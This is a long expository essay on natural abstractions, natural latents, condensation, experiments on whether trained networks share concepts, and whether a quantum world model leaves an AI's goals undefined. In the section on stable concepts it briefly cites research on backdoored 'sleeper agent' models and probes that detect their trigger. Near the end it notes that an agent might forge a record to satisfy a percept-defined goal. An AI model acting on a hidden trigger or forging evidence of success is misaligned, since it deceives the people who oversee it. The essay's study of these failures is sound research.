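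Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some division into parts, and usually imagine those parts as separate in space or time. This assumption seems modest for chunks of gas. But every row of the table had the same memory contents, so the division affects the result as much as the contents do.

### Natural latents and redundant records

In physics, a redundant record must likewise be readable from each of several parts. For ordinary classical variables, the two requirements even come down to the same inequality. If H(S | F) is the uncertainty about S that remains after one reads a fragment F, then quantum Darwinism's requirement for a record, I(S:F) ≥ (1 − δ)H(S), amounts to

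H(S | F) ≤ δH(S).

This is Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition with an error of δH(S). The comparison and the examples that follow are inferences from the two definitions.

Riedel and colleagues' model with nine environment spins satisfies both criteria. Each of its three fragments reveals the whole history, and the history determines the fragments' readings, so the history is a natural latent. The state in the first round is also redundant, but it doesn't mediate between the fragments, because they also share the results of the later rounds. The full history determines the first-round state, as the theorem requires.

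The physical criterion, however, doesn't require mediation. The photons in a room carry records of where a chair is and of many other things, and the criterion can be met without a variable that explains everything they share. It also allows other parts of the world to contain no record of the chair, whereas a natural latent must be readable from every part on the list.

A deeper difference is where the probabilities come from. Wentworth and Lorell start with a joint distribution for the observables that Alice and Bob already agree on. The set selection problem arises because quantum theory provides many distributions, for variables that may have no common refinement. In the earlier example, the values of two spins match along z and also along x. If Alice observes the values along z and Bob those along x, each has an exact natural latent, which is the value the two spins share, but neither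 latent determines the other. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when Alice and Bob have the same observables.

With three spins, in the state (|z+⟩|z+⟩|z+⟩ + |z−⟩|z−⟩|z−⟩)/√2, the natural latent conditions do favour one axis if each spin counts as a part. The values along z all match, so their common value is a natural latent. Along x, any two values are independent but together determine the third. The only variable that can be read from every spin separately is a constant, which doesn't explain the relation between the three values, so no natural latent exists. Riedel and colleagues' physical criterion also favours z, but it applies to the quantum state itself, while the natural latent conditions can be used to compare z and x only after someone proposes them as candidates.

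### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't show that the world contains many natural latents or that intelligent systems will use them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about both the world and minds. Wentworth summarizes abstraction as keeping whatever information from one chunk of the world is relevant far away. According to the hypothesis, people form most of their concepts this way, and minds with very different designs end up with roughly the same concepts.

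Wentworth and Lorell cite word learning as everyday evidence: babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they heard it. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why different systems might converge. A system that has to pass information through a narrow channel would tend to keep the smallest variable that mediates, and one that can't rely on any single input would tend to track what many inputs reveal. A natural latent fits both descriptions. These are reasons to expect convergence, but they are not part of the proof.

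Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that some abstractions belong to the physical system itself. Each collision between gas molecules amplifies uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, the only useful information left is the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all base their best predictions on those numbers. Wentworth calls this approach to abstraction "territory-first" because it starts from the physics instead of any particular mind.

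Critics answered in 2026 that even the gas example depends on choices that don't follow from the physics. To define the entropy of a classical gas, physicists divide phase space into cells, but the laws of motion don't determine which cells to use. Those laws also work equally well backwards in time, so explaining why entropy increases requires the further assumption that the universe began with very low entropy. Temperature has no single microscopic basis, since it is related to the kinetic energy of molecules in a gas but to something else in radiation.

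Only some of these points count against natural latents. Using smaller cells of equal size shifts the entropy by a constant, and energy is still conserved. Natural latents also don't need a single microscopic basis, because the conditions concern only what can be learned from the parts and what information they share.

The objection is stronger when it concerns precision. Suppose the two parts are the exact states of an isolated classical gas at two different times. The laws are deterministic and reversible, so each state determines the other. Every detail is then redundant, and the natural latent is the full list of positions and velocities, not the energy. The energy is a natural latent only for observers whose measurements have limited precision. Wentworth allows for this by assuming that even a superintelligence would be slightly uncertain about a real gas.

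For the gas, however, this dependence on the observer is weak. Errors grow exponentially, so each extra decimal digit of precision extends predictions by only about the same short time. Observers with very different instruments therefore soon have to use the same few numbers. The numbers they use may differ more just after someone opens a valve, when local differences in pressure still help to predict what the gas will do.

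An observer might care about something that the natural latent leaves out, such as the position of one particular molecule. Caring about the molecule doesn't make it more predictable, and the usual few numbers are still the best summary for predicting its distant future. But those numbers contain almost no information about where the molecule is, so they don't help an observer whose goal depends on its position. Physics can determine which information survives, but that may not be the information an observer needs for a particular goal.

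The critics' other argument from physics is that a newer theory doesn't always reduce smoothly to the older one. Newtonian gravity is supposed to be the limit of general relativity as the speed of light goes to infinity. In that limit, the single geometry of spacetime splits into separate structures for time and space, and physicists had to reformulate Newton's theory geometrically to make the limit precise. Similarly, ray optics predicts infinite brightness where light rays focus, but real light forms a pattern of fringes there. Physicists need rays to explain where the pattern lies and waves to explain its details.

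Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies even without a smooth limit, provided that the old and new theories give the same probabilities for the chosen observations and the new theory explains how those observations are related. A planet's orbit, which many separate observations reveal, could therefore carry over from Newton's theory to Einstein's even if absolute time does not. But the theorem gives no guarantee where the two theories predict different things, as they do at the bright focus in optics, and those may be exactly the situations the new model was built for.

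The critics also doubt that agreement between today's AI systems would support the hypothesis. These systems learn from photographs and texts in which people recorded what interested them, at the scale of everyday life. A model trained only on quantum simulations might develop concepts that don't correspond to dogs or chairs. Agreement would then depend on how engineers train AI systems, which could change. Only experiments on trained models can show how much of the agreement comes from shared data.

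Some of the concepts people care about most may be hard to translate. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that love and humour, and probably consciousness, are natural for humans because of how human minds work, and may be less natural for AIs. Humour affects what many people say and do, so a model that explains these effects would arguably need to track it. However, knowing what people have laughed at so far doesn't settle how they would extend the concept to new cases. This was the commenter's main concern, since how people's values develop as they reflect may also depend on the structure of their minds.

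### Laws and interventions

*The Plan − 2025 Update* notes that natural latents identify which information matters but not how best to represent it, and that they don't provide the laws that relate one high-level variable to another. An agent needs these laws to plan, because it has to predict how the things it cares about will change.

The theory of lumpable Markov chains addresses this. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. If we group the states into cells, the chain is lumpable when all the states in a cell have the same probability of moving into any given cell. We then need to know only the current cell, not the exact state, to predict the probabilities of the next cell.

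For example, suppose a walker in de Blanc's five-cell corridor moves left or right at random and stays put if it tries to move past an end. We can group the positions by their distance from the middle: {3}, {2, 4} and {1, 5}. From position 2 or 4, the walker moves to the middle or an end with equal probability. From either end, it stays put or moves inward with equal probability. The grouping is therefore lumpable, so the current group predicts future groups as well as the exact position does. But the grouping doesn't distinguish the right end from the left, so it is useless to an agent that wants to stand at the right end. It also fails for an agent that chooses its moves, since moving left leads from position 2 to an end but from position 4 to the middle.

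The walker's distance from the middle isn't a natural latent between distant times either, because the later distance is almost independent of the earlier one. Wentworth and Lorell instead consider chains in which one component of the state almost certainly stays the same for a long time while the rest becomes unpredictable. For example, the walker could be in one of two corridors joined by a door that hardly ever opens. Either state, earlier or later, is enough to tell which corridor the walker is in, and the corridor explains nearly everything the two states share. Lumpability requires a variable to predict its own future, whereas a natural latent has to contain what the parts have in common. A goal may need both properties, since an agent has to recognise what it wants and plan for it.

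Theories of causal abstraction add a requirement about interventions. Two different models could describe the earlier pair of bits that agree 80% of the time. In one, X₁ influences X₂. In the other, a hidden bit influences both. The models assign the same probabilities to observations, but if someone sets X₁ to 1, the first gives an 80% probability that X₂ will be 1, and the second gives 50%. For a simple model to be a causal abstraction of a detailed one, intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the simple model.

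Wentworth and Lorell's condition of agreement on observables doesn't by itself cover interventions, so Alice and Bob could agree on everything they passively observe and still disagree about what an action would do. *What is Abstraction?*, an early essay on natural abstractions, focuses on causal models and describes a natural abstraction as a large set of questions about a system that all take roughly the same information to answer.

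### Condensation

The four memory cells had no natural latent under the finest division because a single variable had to be readable from every cell. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows several latents, each connected to only some of the observables. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep answers in notebooks and tag each notebook with one or more questions. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

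Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook contains the equations, a clerk who is asked about both subjects has to fetch the same material twice. Putting the equations in a third notebook, tagged with both subjects, avoids this. The notebooks correspond to latent variables. A condensation is perfect if the clerk never fetches more information than the answers contain, whichever questions a visitor asks.

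The memory-cell example, which isn't Demski's, has a perfect condensation. One notebook holds the first bit and has tags for its two cells, and another holds the second bit and has tags for the other two. A natural latent is the special case in which one notebook has all the tags and every other notebook has only one.

Eisenstat proved that any two approximately perfect condensations of the same variables must approximately correspond. People who organise their knowledge well in this sense could therefore translate between their concepts. But as Demski notes, perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. Take three bits, where the third shows whether the first two differ. Any two of them are independent, so they have no common information to put in a shared notebook. The clerk needs three one-bit notebooks to answer all three questions, although the answers contain only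 two bits of information. Demski also points out that condensation ignores how much computation is needed, so a notebook could be short but very hard to use.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would prefer a theory in which agents can share concepts without this assumption. Demski observes that the existing mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since it describes conditions under which one set of latents is correct, apart from relabelling.

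*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) discusses cases in which the correspondence is looser. In a random walk, for example, a position goes up or down by one at each step. One model might use the positions at certain times as its latents, and another the positions at different times. Both choices work because, once the position at one time is known, the earlier steps give no further information about the later ones. The two sets of latents don't match one to one, but a few positions from one model approximately determine each position in the other. When translated, a goal about a single variable in one model would become a goal about several variables in the other.

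The theorem's implications are less clear for systems that have structure at every scale. Near its critical temperature, a simple model of a magnet contains large regions that point up or down, with smaller, similarly shaped islands inside them. Physicists describe such systems with renormalisation schemes, which replace groups of detailed variables with coarser ones, and different schemes group them differently. Eisenstat wants to know what the theorem implies about how two such schemes are related, but the question is still open.

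## Whether trained AI models arrive at the same concepts

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which a concept translates from one model to another, but finding out what trained networks contain requires experiments. Researchers have tested whether concepts are shared, meaning that separately trained networks both have them; unique, meaning that there is only one good way to divide a network's activity into concepts; and stable, meaning that they survive further training. Stability is the property closest to the problem of preserving a goal while the world model improves.

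All the experiments examine a network's activations, which are the lists of numbers its layers produce from an input such as a picture or a sentence. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The arrangement of a layer's points is its representation of the inputs.

### Shared concepts

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality. This resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis but is specifically about neural networks. They reasoned that fewer representations work for a network that has to do many tasks than for one that does a few. They also expected larger networks to be better at finding the best representation and to favour simple ones.

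To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues gave both the same items and found each item's nearest neighbours in each network's space. The score is the average fraction of neighbours the two networks share. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. At that score, about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. They left open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

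Later studies found problems with the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. When there are few items to compare, points with many dimensions look somewhat alike by chance. Deep networks are also more likely to get a high score by chance, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers mean more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that captions no longer matched their images, and recalculated the best score each time. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling normally produced.

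Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Much of the trend disappeared for measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities among the items. With one such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

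You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they joined all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models' trees had in common. This agreement remained after the correction in all 204 pairs and generally grew with model size. They then reduced the weight of each shared link according to how much its length differed between the two models. When a 10% difference reduced a link's weight to about 0.39, the agreement fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. At a setting ten times stricter, about 6% remained. Lower scores are expected under any stricter rule, but the growth with model size also weakened.

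A more serious objection is that 1,024 items are too few to test anything but coarse agreement. Two models may pick the same neighbour for a picture of a car because there is only one other car in the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original items but searched for their neighbours among as many as 15 million others. The fraction of the ten nearest neighbours shared by a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more to choose from, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make.

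Two models of the same type, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Vision and language models also still agreed about as well as before when Koepke et al. counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours (150,000 of 15 million). The models therefore agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Short captions explain only part of this difference. In a separate test with captions of up to 500 words, longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. You et al. used the same 1,024 items as the original study, so the objection to that study probably applies to their trees too.

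These scores don't directly measure whether a goal would carry over to a new model. A goal about dogs can carry over only if the new model's activations determine whether a dog is present. Two models could both meet this condition and still differ in which dogs they represent as most alike, so a low score doesn't prove that translation is impossible. A high score also doesn't prove that both models classify the same things as dogs.

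Some of the agreement may have nothing to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained, randomly initialised models, but only 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes the untrained models' high score to their similar architecture. Chance may also contribute, because CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it reports no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

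Networks can also behave alike without having the same representation. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes 20 pairs of networks with different training histories that then went through the same further training. Afterwards, networks with either history averaged about 98.5% accuracy, and paired networks gave different answers to fewer than 3% of the test items. But a score measuring how much their training histories still affected their representations was clearly above zero. Matching behaviour is therefore weak evidence that two networks share concepts.

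Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the idea that many tasks push networks towards one representation. The test used a simple, fully known world made up of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Park trained small language models on seven geometric tasks, such as computing the distance between two cities or determining whether two line segments cross. The models received only code names for the cities and the answers to the questions, not the coordinates. In most cases, Park could recover the coordinates from a model's activations with a linear formula.

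Models trained on only one task arranged the cities very differently from one another, even when each did its task well. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, for example, while the angle task produced a curved sheet. Models trained on two or three tasks had much more similar representations, with a CKA of around 0.85 in the later layers, even when they had no task in common. This supports the idea that training on more tasks leads networks to share concepts. However, all seven tasks depend only on the cities' positions, so representing position would be useful for any model trained on several of them.

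### Unique concepts

Even if two networks have the same representations, people still have to divide those representations into concepts. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions in the activation space, called features. It describes each activation as a sum of a few features, and it is trained to reproduce the activation accurately with as few of them as possible. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature to work out what it represents. Some hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the features the network actually uses.

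Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same language model and the same data. The autoencoders in a pair differed only in the random numbers they started from. Paulo and Belrose matched each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other so as to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the match was close, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that reproduces it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

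Autoencoders with about 32,000 features, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Those with 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. In a comparison of nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned counterpart in another autoencoder responded to short groups of letters inside longer words.

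Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. An older type of autoencoder also gave more consistent results than the type Paulo and Belrose mainly studied. They regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the network's concepts.

The size of the dictionary also affects what it contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether it then reconstructed the model's activations more accurately. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the dictionary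 already had.

Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger dictionary can therefore contain combinations of concepts instead of more basic ones. In their illustration, a small dictionary has six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes. A larger dictionary has nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that representing a blue square takes one feature instead of two.

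In this example, the nine features are a common refinement of colour and shape. A goal about blue things would carry over, because one could count all three features that include blue. The two dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained from different random numbers may have no such simple relation. But an autoencoder computes its features from the network's activations, so the activations are a common refinement of any two dictionaries. Different dictionaries are therefore like groupings of a die's faces by parity and by height, which also have a common refinement, and unlike spin along z and spin along x, which have none.

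Later work suggests that the disagreement matters less than the percentages imply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear when they trained another autoencoder. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reproduce the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare patterns in the wording. Groups of these unreliable features also tended to span the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run, just as many pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A goal defined over a whole subspace might therefore avoid the dependence on random numbers that a goal tied to one unreliable feature would have.

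Concepts can also fail to be unique when researchers look for an entire algorithm in a network. To test whether an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, they use a map between the two to change one of the algorithm's variables inside the network, usually to the value it would have for another input. They then check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same change.

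In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of any network if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. One condition is that different inputs must produce different activations, so that no information about the input is lost. They also applied such maps to language models with random weights, using a task that requires working out who receives something in a sentence such as "Mary and John had lunch, and John gave a book to". The models had learned nothing, but with the right map they passed the test for causal abstraction 100% of the time, because the map in effect did the computation that the network was supposed to do.

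The same problem affects translation maps for goals, because a complicated enough map amounts to a separate model of the old concept. Most researchers use only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction can miss real concepts, since networks seem to store some information nonlinearly. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be allowed to be. But they found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the complexity required still provides some evidence about what a network has learned.

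### Stable concepts

A linear probe is a simple way to locate a concept in a network. Researchers record the network's activations for labelled examples and find the direction that best separates, say, harmful requests from harmless ones. If the same probe works after the network has changed, the network still represents the concept along roughly the same direction.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four language models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The developers had trained one successor to follow instructions in a chat, and DeepSeek had trained the other on 800,000 examples it prepared with a stronger reasoning model, a process called distillation. The 450 test prompts use alarming words in both harmless and harmful requests, such as how to kill a Python process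 (a running program) and how to kill a person.

The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The angles measure how far the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one turned during the further training.

| Original model | AUC on original | AUC on distilled successor | AUC on chat successor |
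|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (35°) | 0.872 (34°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (35°) | 0.925 (24°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (31°) | 0.926 (17°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (31°) | 0.938 (17°) |

The probes worked about as well as before, although the harmfulness direction had turned by as much as 35 degrees. Directions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts during distillation, so the turn does not seem specific to harmfulness. Part of it was probably into directions that the probes ignore.

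On a second set of prompts, the original probes flagged between 29% and 42% of requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. This makes it less certain what the probes detect, since they partly respond to the appearance of harm. After distillation, the same probes flagged between 38% and 68% of these requests. A probe can therefore keep ranking prompts about as well as before while its cut-off point stops working. If an agent's goal was to avoid anything above the cut-off, that goal would change even though the probe's direction had kept most of its meaning.

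Further training can also change how a network uses a concept. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, when developers train a model to be a useful assistant. Probes for a text's authorship changed little at the positions where the model reads the text, but at the position where it forms its answer, they carried over only partly, and in one case hardly at all. Finding an old concept in a new model therefore doesn't show that the model still uses it in the same way.

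Some probes still work after the model has gone through a long period of further ordinary training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that use a model's internal activity to predict its performance on tasks. One type, trained on the model after 200,000 steps, still had an AUC of about 0.75 when applied to the finished model. Another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56, close to chance. These probes predict task success rather than locate a concept such as harm, so they are only indirect evidence that concepts are stable. The results also show that a probe's design affects whether it keeps working as the model trains.

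In all these studies, the later model inherited the earlier one's weights. A successor trained from scratch is a harder case, and closer to replacing one ontology with another. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in their input. A direction that detected the trigger in one sleeper agent also worked in others built from the same original model, but not in those built from a different one. The second group may still have had the concept, represented by a different direction, but finding that direction would take new labelled examples or a map between the two models.

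Park further trained a model that had learned all seven tasks, using questions that included 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis. The new cities enlarged the set of things the model had to represent, as when a die turns out to be able to land on its edge. If the model had a general concept of position, it should have been able to place the new cities among the old ones.

Whether the model represented the new cities in the same way as the old ones depended on the tasks used to introduce them. When those tasks involved angles and compass directions, a formula that Park had fitted only to the old cities also located the new ones fairly well. When they included the distance task, the formula's errors were typically almost ten times as large. The model had stored the new cities in a part of its internal representation that the formula didn't read from, and it often failed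 to use them properly in other tasks. A model that had learned about Atlantis from the beginning placed its cities as accurately as any others, so the new cities' unusual location wasn't the cause.

A concept can thus remain stable across everything a model has already learned and still fail to cover what it learns next. For instance, a goal to keep people near the equator might work for every city the model learned earlier but fail to apply to Atlantis, which it learned later. Checking the goal on familiar cases wouldn't reveal the problem. Park's models were small and trained on an artificial world, so it is unclear how often this happens in large language models.

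### Models trained on human data

Even much stronger agreement than this would not refute critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis, who attribute the agreement to shared human data. Models trained on such data should agree whether the critics are right or the world itself favours certain concepts.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. They add that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge, and that they see less convergence so far in robotics. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It considers a more modest reading, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever process generates their observations. For current models,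 that process includes human choices about what to record.

Existing experiments suggest that changing the data or the tasks can reduce agreement between models. The vision and language models that Koepke and colleagues compared both learned from material people had produced, often about the same objects. Changing only the medium from text to images was enough to remove most of their agreement on details. Park's models all learned about the same cities, but training them on different tasks was enough to give them different representations.

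A very different learner might sense magnetic fields or ground vibrations and perform tasks that no person has needed to do. It might still need a concept of solid objects if they affected its readings and its success, but it would have less reason to distinguish a chair from a table. A better test would be to train such a learner on recordings that people hadn't selected for their own purposes, then check whether a simple map could recover human concepts from its activations. Success would be much stronger evidence that the structure of the world leads learners to those concepts. If the map failed, that would show that at least one capable learner could do without the concepts, or without representing them in an accessible form.

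The agreement among current models is still useful to engineers who expect to replace one model with another trained on similar data. They have some reason to expect the new model to contain counterparts of the old model's broad categories. They have much less reason to expect this for fine distinctions, or when the new model learns mainly from its own experiments.

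## Whether the set selection problem reaches an AI's values

An AI that learns mainly from its own experiments may come to describe the world with quantum theory, as physicists did. Its designers would then face the set selection problem as well as the usual difficulty of finding old concepts in a new model. One can state the worry as an argument:

1. The AI's goal is a function of coarse variables in its old world model, such as whether a diamond is in a vault.
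2. The AI may adopt a quantum world model.
3. Quantum theory allows many incompatible consistent sets of histories and gives no reason to prefer any of them.
4. Therefore the new world model doesn't determine what the goal refers to.

The first two steps come from de Blanc, whose temperature agent goes through this change. The third comes from the critics of consistent histories, and Griffiths accepts it too. The conclusion is a new inference, as are most of the replies discussed here.

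Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, comes close to making this argument in a comment on *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an essay that applies a theory of ideal agents to quantum physics. Kosoy considers an agent whose utility function is a self-adjoint operator, the mathematical object that represents a measurable quantity such as energy. The agent maximises the operator's average value. Kosoy still sees an ontological crisis, because an agent that didn't start out knowing quantum theory would have to translate its values into this form. Kosoy adds that de Blanc's method can't help because a quantum ontology is not a Markov decision process, the standard model with ordinary states and transition probabilities. In a related online discussion, another researcher points out that an agent could instead average its losses over a decoherent set of worlds,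 but that the result would generally depend on the set it chose.

However, even if the theory prefers no set, the argument's conclusion follows only if the goal's value changes from one set to another, which it doesn't for many goals.

### Goals about a single moment

Suppose the goal concerns one property at one time, with projector P, and the state at that time is |ψ⟩. By the Born rule, its probability is the squared length of P|ψ⟩. A consistent set may also specify earlier events, which divide |ψ⟩ into branch states |h₁⟩, |h₂⟩ and so on. The probability of the property in that set is

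|P|h₁⟩|² + |P|h₂⟩|² + …

The branch states add up to |ψ⟩, and in a consistent set the vectors P|h₁⟩, P|h₂⟩ and so on have zero overlap. Their squared lengths therefore add up to the squared length of P|ψ⟩, whatever earlier events the set includes. Griffiths compares choosing between sets that contain the same conditional probability to choosing a gauge in electromagnetism, which changes the mathematics but not the answer.

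"The amount of diamond now" is a goal of this kind. Let Pₙ be the projector for "exactly n carbon atoms are bonded to four others", and let uₙ be the utility of that amount. The expected utility is the sum of uₙ‖Pₙ|ψ⟩‖² over all n. This is the average value of a self-adjoint operator, so Kosoy's agent could have this goal without choosing a set of histories.

An agent also has to take account of its evidence, which is in its memory. The memory and the diamond are separate parts of the world, so their projectors commute. Whether the diamond exists, given what the memory now contains, is therefore still a question about a single moment.

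Griffiths gives an example with three detectors, C, D and E, and a photon in an equal superposition of the three channels leading to them. In one set, each detector fires with probability 1/3. In another, there is a 2/3 probability that the detectors end in a superposition of "only C fired" and "only D fired", and a 1/3 probability that E fires. A goal that E should fire has the value 1/3 in both sets. A goal that either C or D should fire has the value 2/3 in both, because its projector covers both results and all their superpositions. The second set excludes only goals that distinguish C from D, such as one that C should fire, and the Born rule still gives that goal the value 1/3.

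The designers do have to choose the projector. If two candidates P and Q are nearly the same, the choice matters little, because their probabilities differ by at most the size of P − Q. For two lines in Hilbert space one degree apart, the size is sin 1°, or less than 0.02. But if P and Q are different and commute, the size is always 1. In some state, one property then certainly holds and the other certainly doesn't, and an agent that searches hard enough may produce that state. Two definitions of a chemical bond with different cut-offs could disagree in this way. This is the diamond maximizer's difficulty with edge cases, and it arises just as easily in classical physics.

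Goals with non-commuting parts are harder. Suppose an agent gets one point if a spin is up along z and another if it is up along x. No set contains both properties at the same moment, but the goal still has a definite expected value in every state, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The best state is spin up along the axis halfway between z and x, which gives each property a probability of about 0.85, for an expected total of 1.71 points. If the agent instead gets a point only when the spin is up along both axes, the goal corresponds to no projector. Measuring one axis after the other doesn't settle its value either, because the probabilities depend on which axis comes first. The set selection problem therefore affects goals that require incompatible properties together, but not goals that add up their separate values.

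### Goals about whole histories

The claim "the diamond was never destroyed" is about many moments. Giving it a probability requires choosing the times at which to ask whether the diamond is intact, and the resulting set of histories has to be consistent.

In an artificial example, a two-state system starts out intact and, if undisturbed, turns steadily towards the destroyed state, which it is certain to reach after an hour. One set of histories specifies whether the system is intact at ten evenly spaced times. The system's state turns by 9 degrees between one time and the next, so the history "intact at all ten times" has a squared length of (cos 9°)²⁰, or about 0.78. With a hundred times, the squared length is about 0.98. These numbers can't be probabilities for an undisturbed system, because its destruction is certain. The consistency condition rejects such sets, so "never destroyed" can't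 be defined simply by adding more times.

The problem is much less serious for an ordinary diamond, because air and light continually record where it is. *The Classical Stance* (Mulder 2024) cites a calculation that air decoheres a dust particle of 10⁻⁵ centimetres in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. One could therefore ask about a diamond every second, or every millisecond, and get histories that are consistent to an excellent approximation. The goal must specify a shortest interval between questions, but any reasonable choice gives nearly the same value.

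Dowker and Kent's standing tree argument covers a property that holds at two times, such as the diamond being in the vault at noon and again at midnight. They prove that one can add that it was there all day, without conflicting with any other extension of the set, only when the two properties are the same after allowing for the Schrödinger evolution between the two times. This means "in the vault" at noon must lead to "in the vault" at midnight and nothing else. If a thief might take the diamond at six and return it at nine, the proof doesn't apply, so it doesn't help in the cases a guard worries about.

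The designers could also turn a goal about a history into one about a single moment by asking for a final record that shows the diamond stayed intact. The probability of that record would be the same in every set that contained it. But the agent might forge the record, the familiar problem with goals defined over percepts. Records can also be ambiguous when histories interfere, as with the particle in the three boxes, where one final state is a record of two different pasts.

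### Letting the goal choose the set

Another reply, suggested by Griffiths's view, is that an AI could choose a set that contains its goal, just as physicists choose the set that contains their question. The theory doesn't favour that set, but it doesn't need to, because the designers' purpose is reason enough to choose it.

The set also has to cover every action the agent might take. Suppose an agent can switch a lamp on or off in the double-slit experiment, and its goal is for the particle to pass through the left slit and land at the bright place. With the lamp on, a photon records which slit the particle used, and the goal has probability 1/4. With the lamp off, the two paths interfere, so the goal has no probability. The agent therefore can't compare the two actions, even though its goal determined the set. Goals about a single moment don't have this problem, because the Born rule gives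 their probabilities for every action.

Even treating an action as a choice takes extra structure. Dowker and Kent point out that the formalism has no significant notion of free will. The initial conditions and the probability rules determine which experiment takes place, and an agent's decision is one more event in a history. Comparing actions requires calculating what would happen under each, and a set of histories that is consistent for one action may be inconsistent for another. The useful questions can also depend on earlier results, for example when someone uses a quantum experiment to decide where to travel. For such cases, Gell-Mann and Hartle suggest branch-dependent sets, in which later coarse-grainings depend on what has happened so far.

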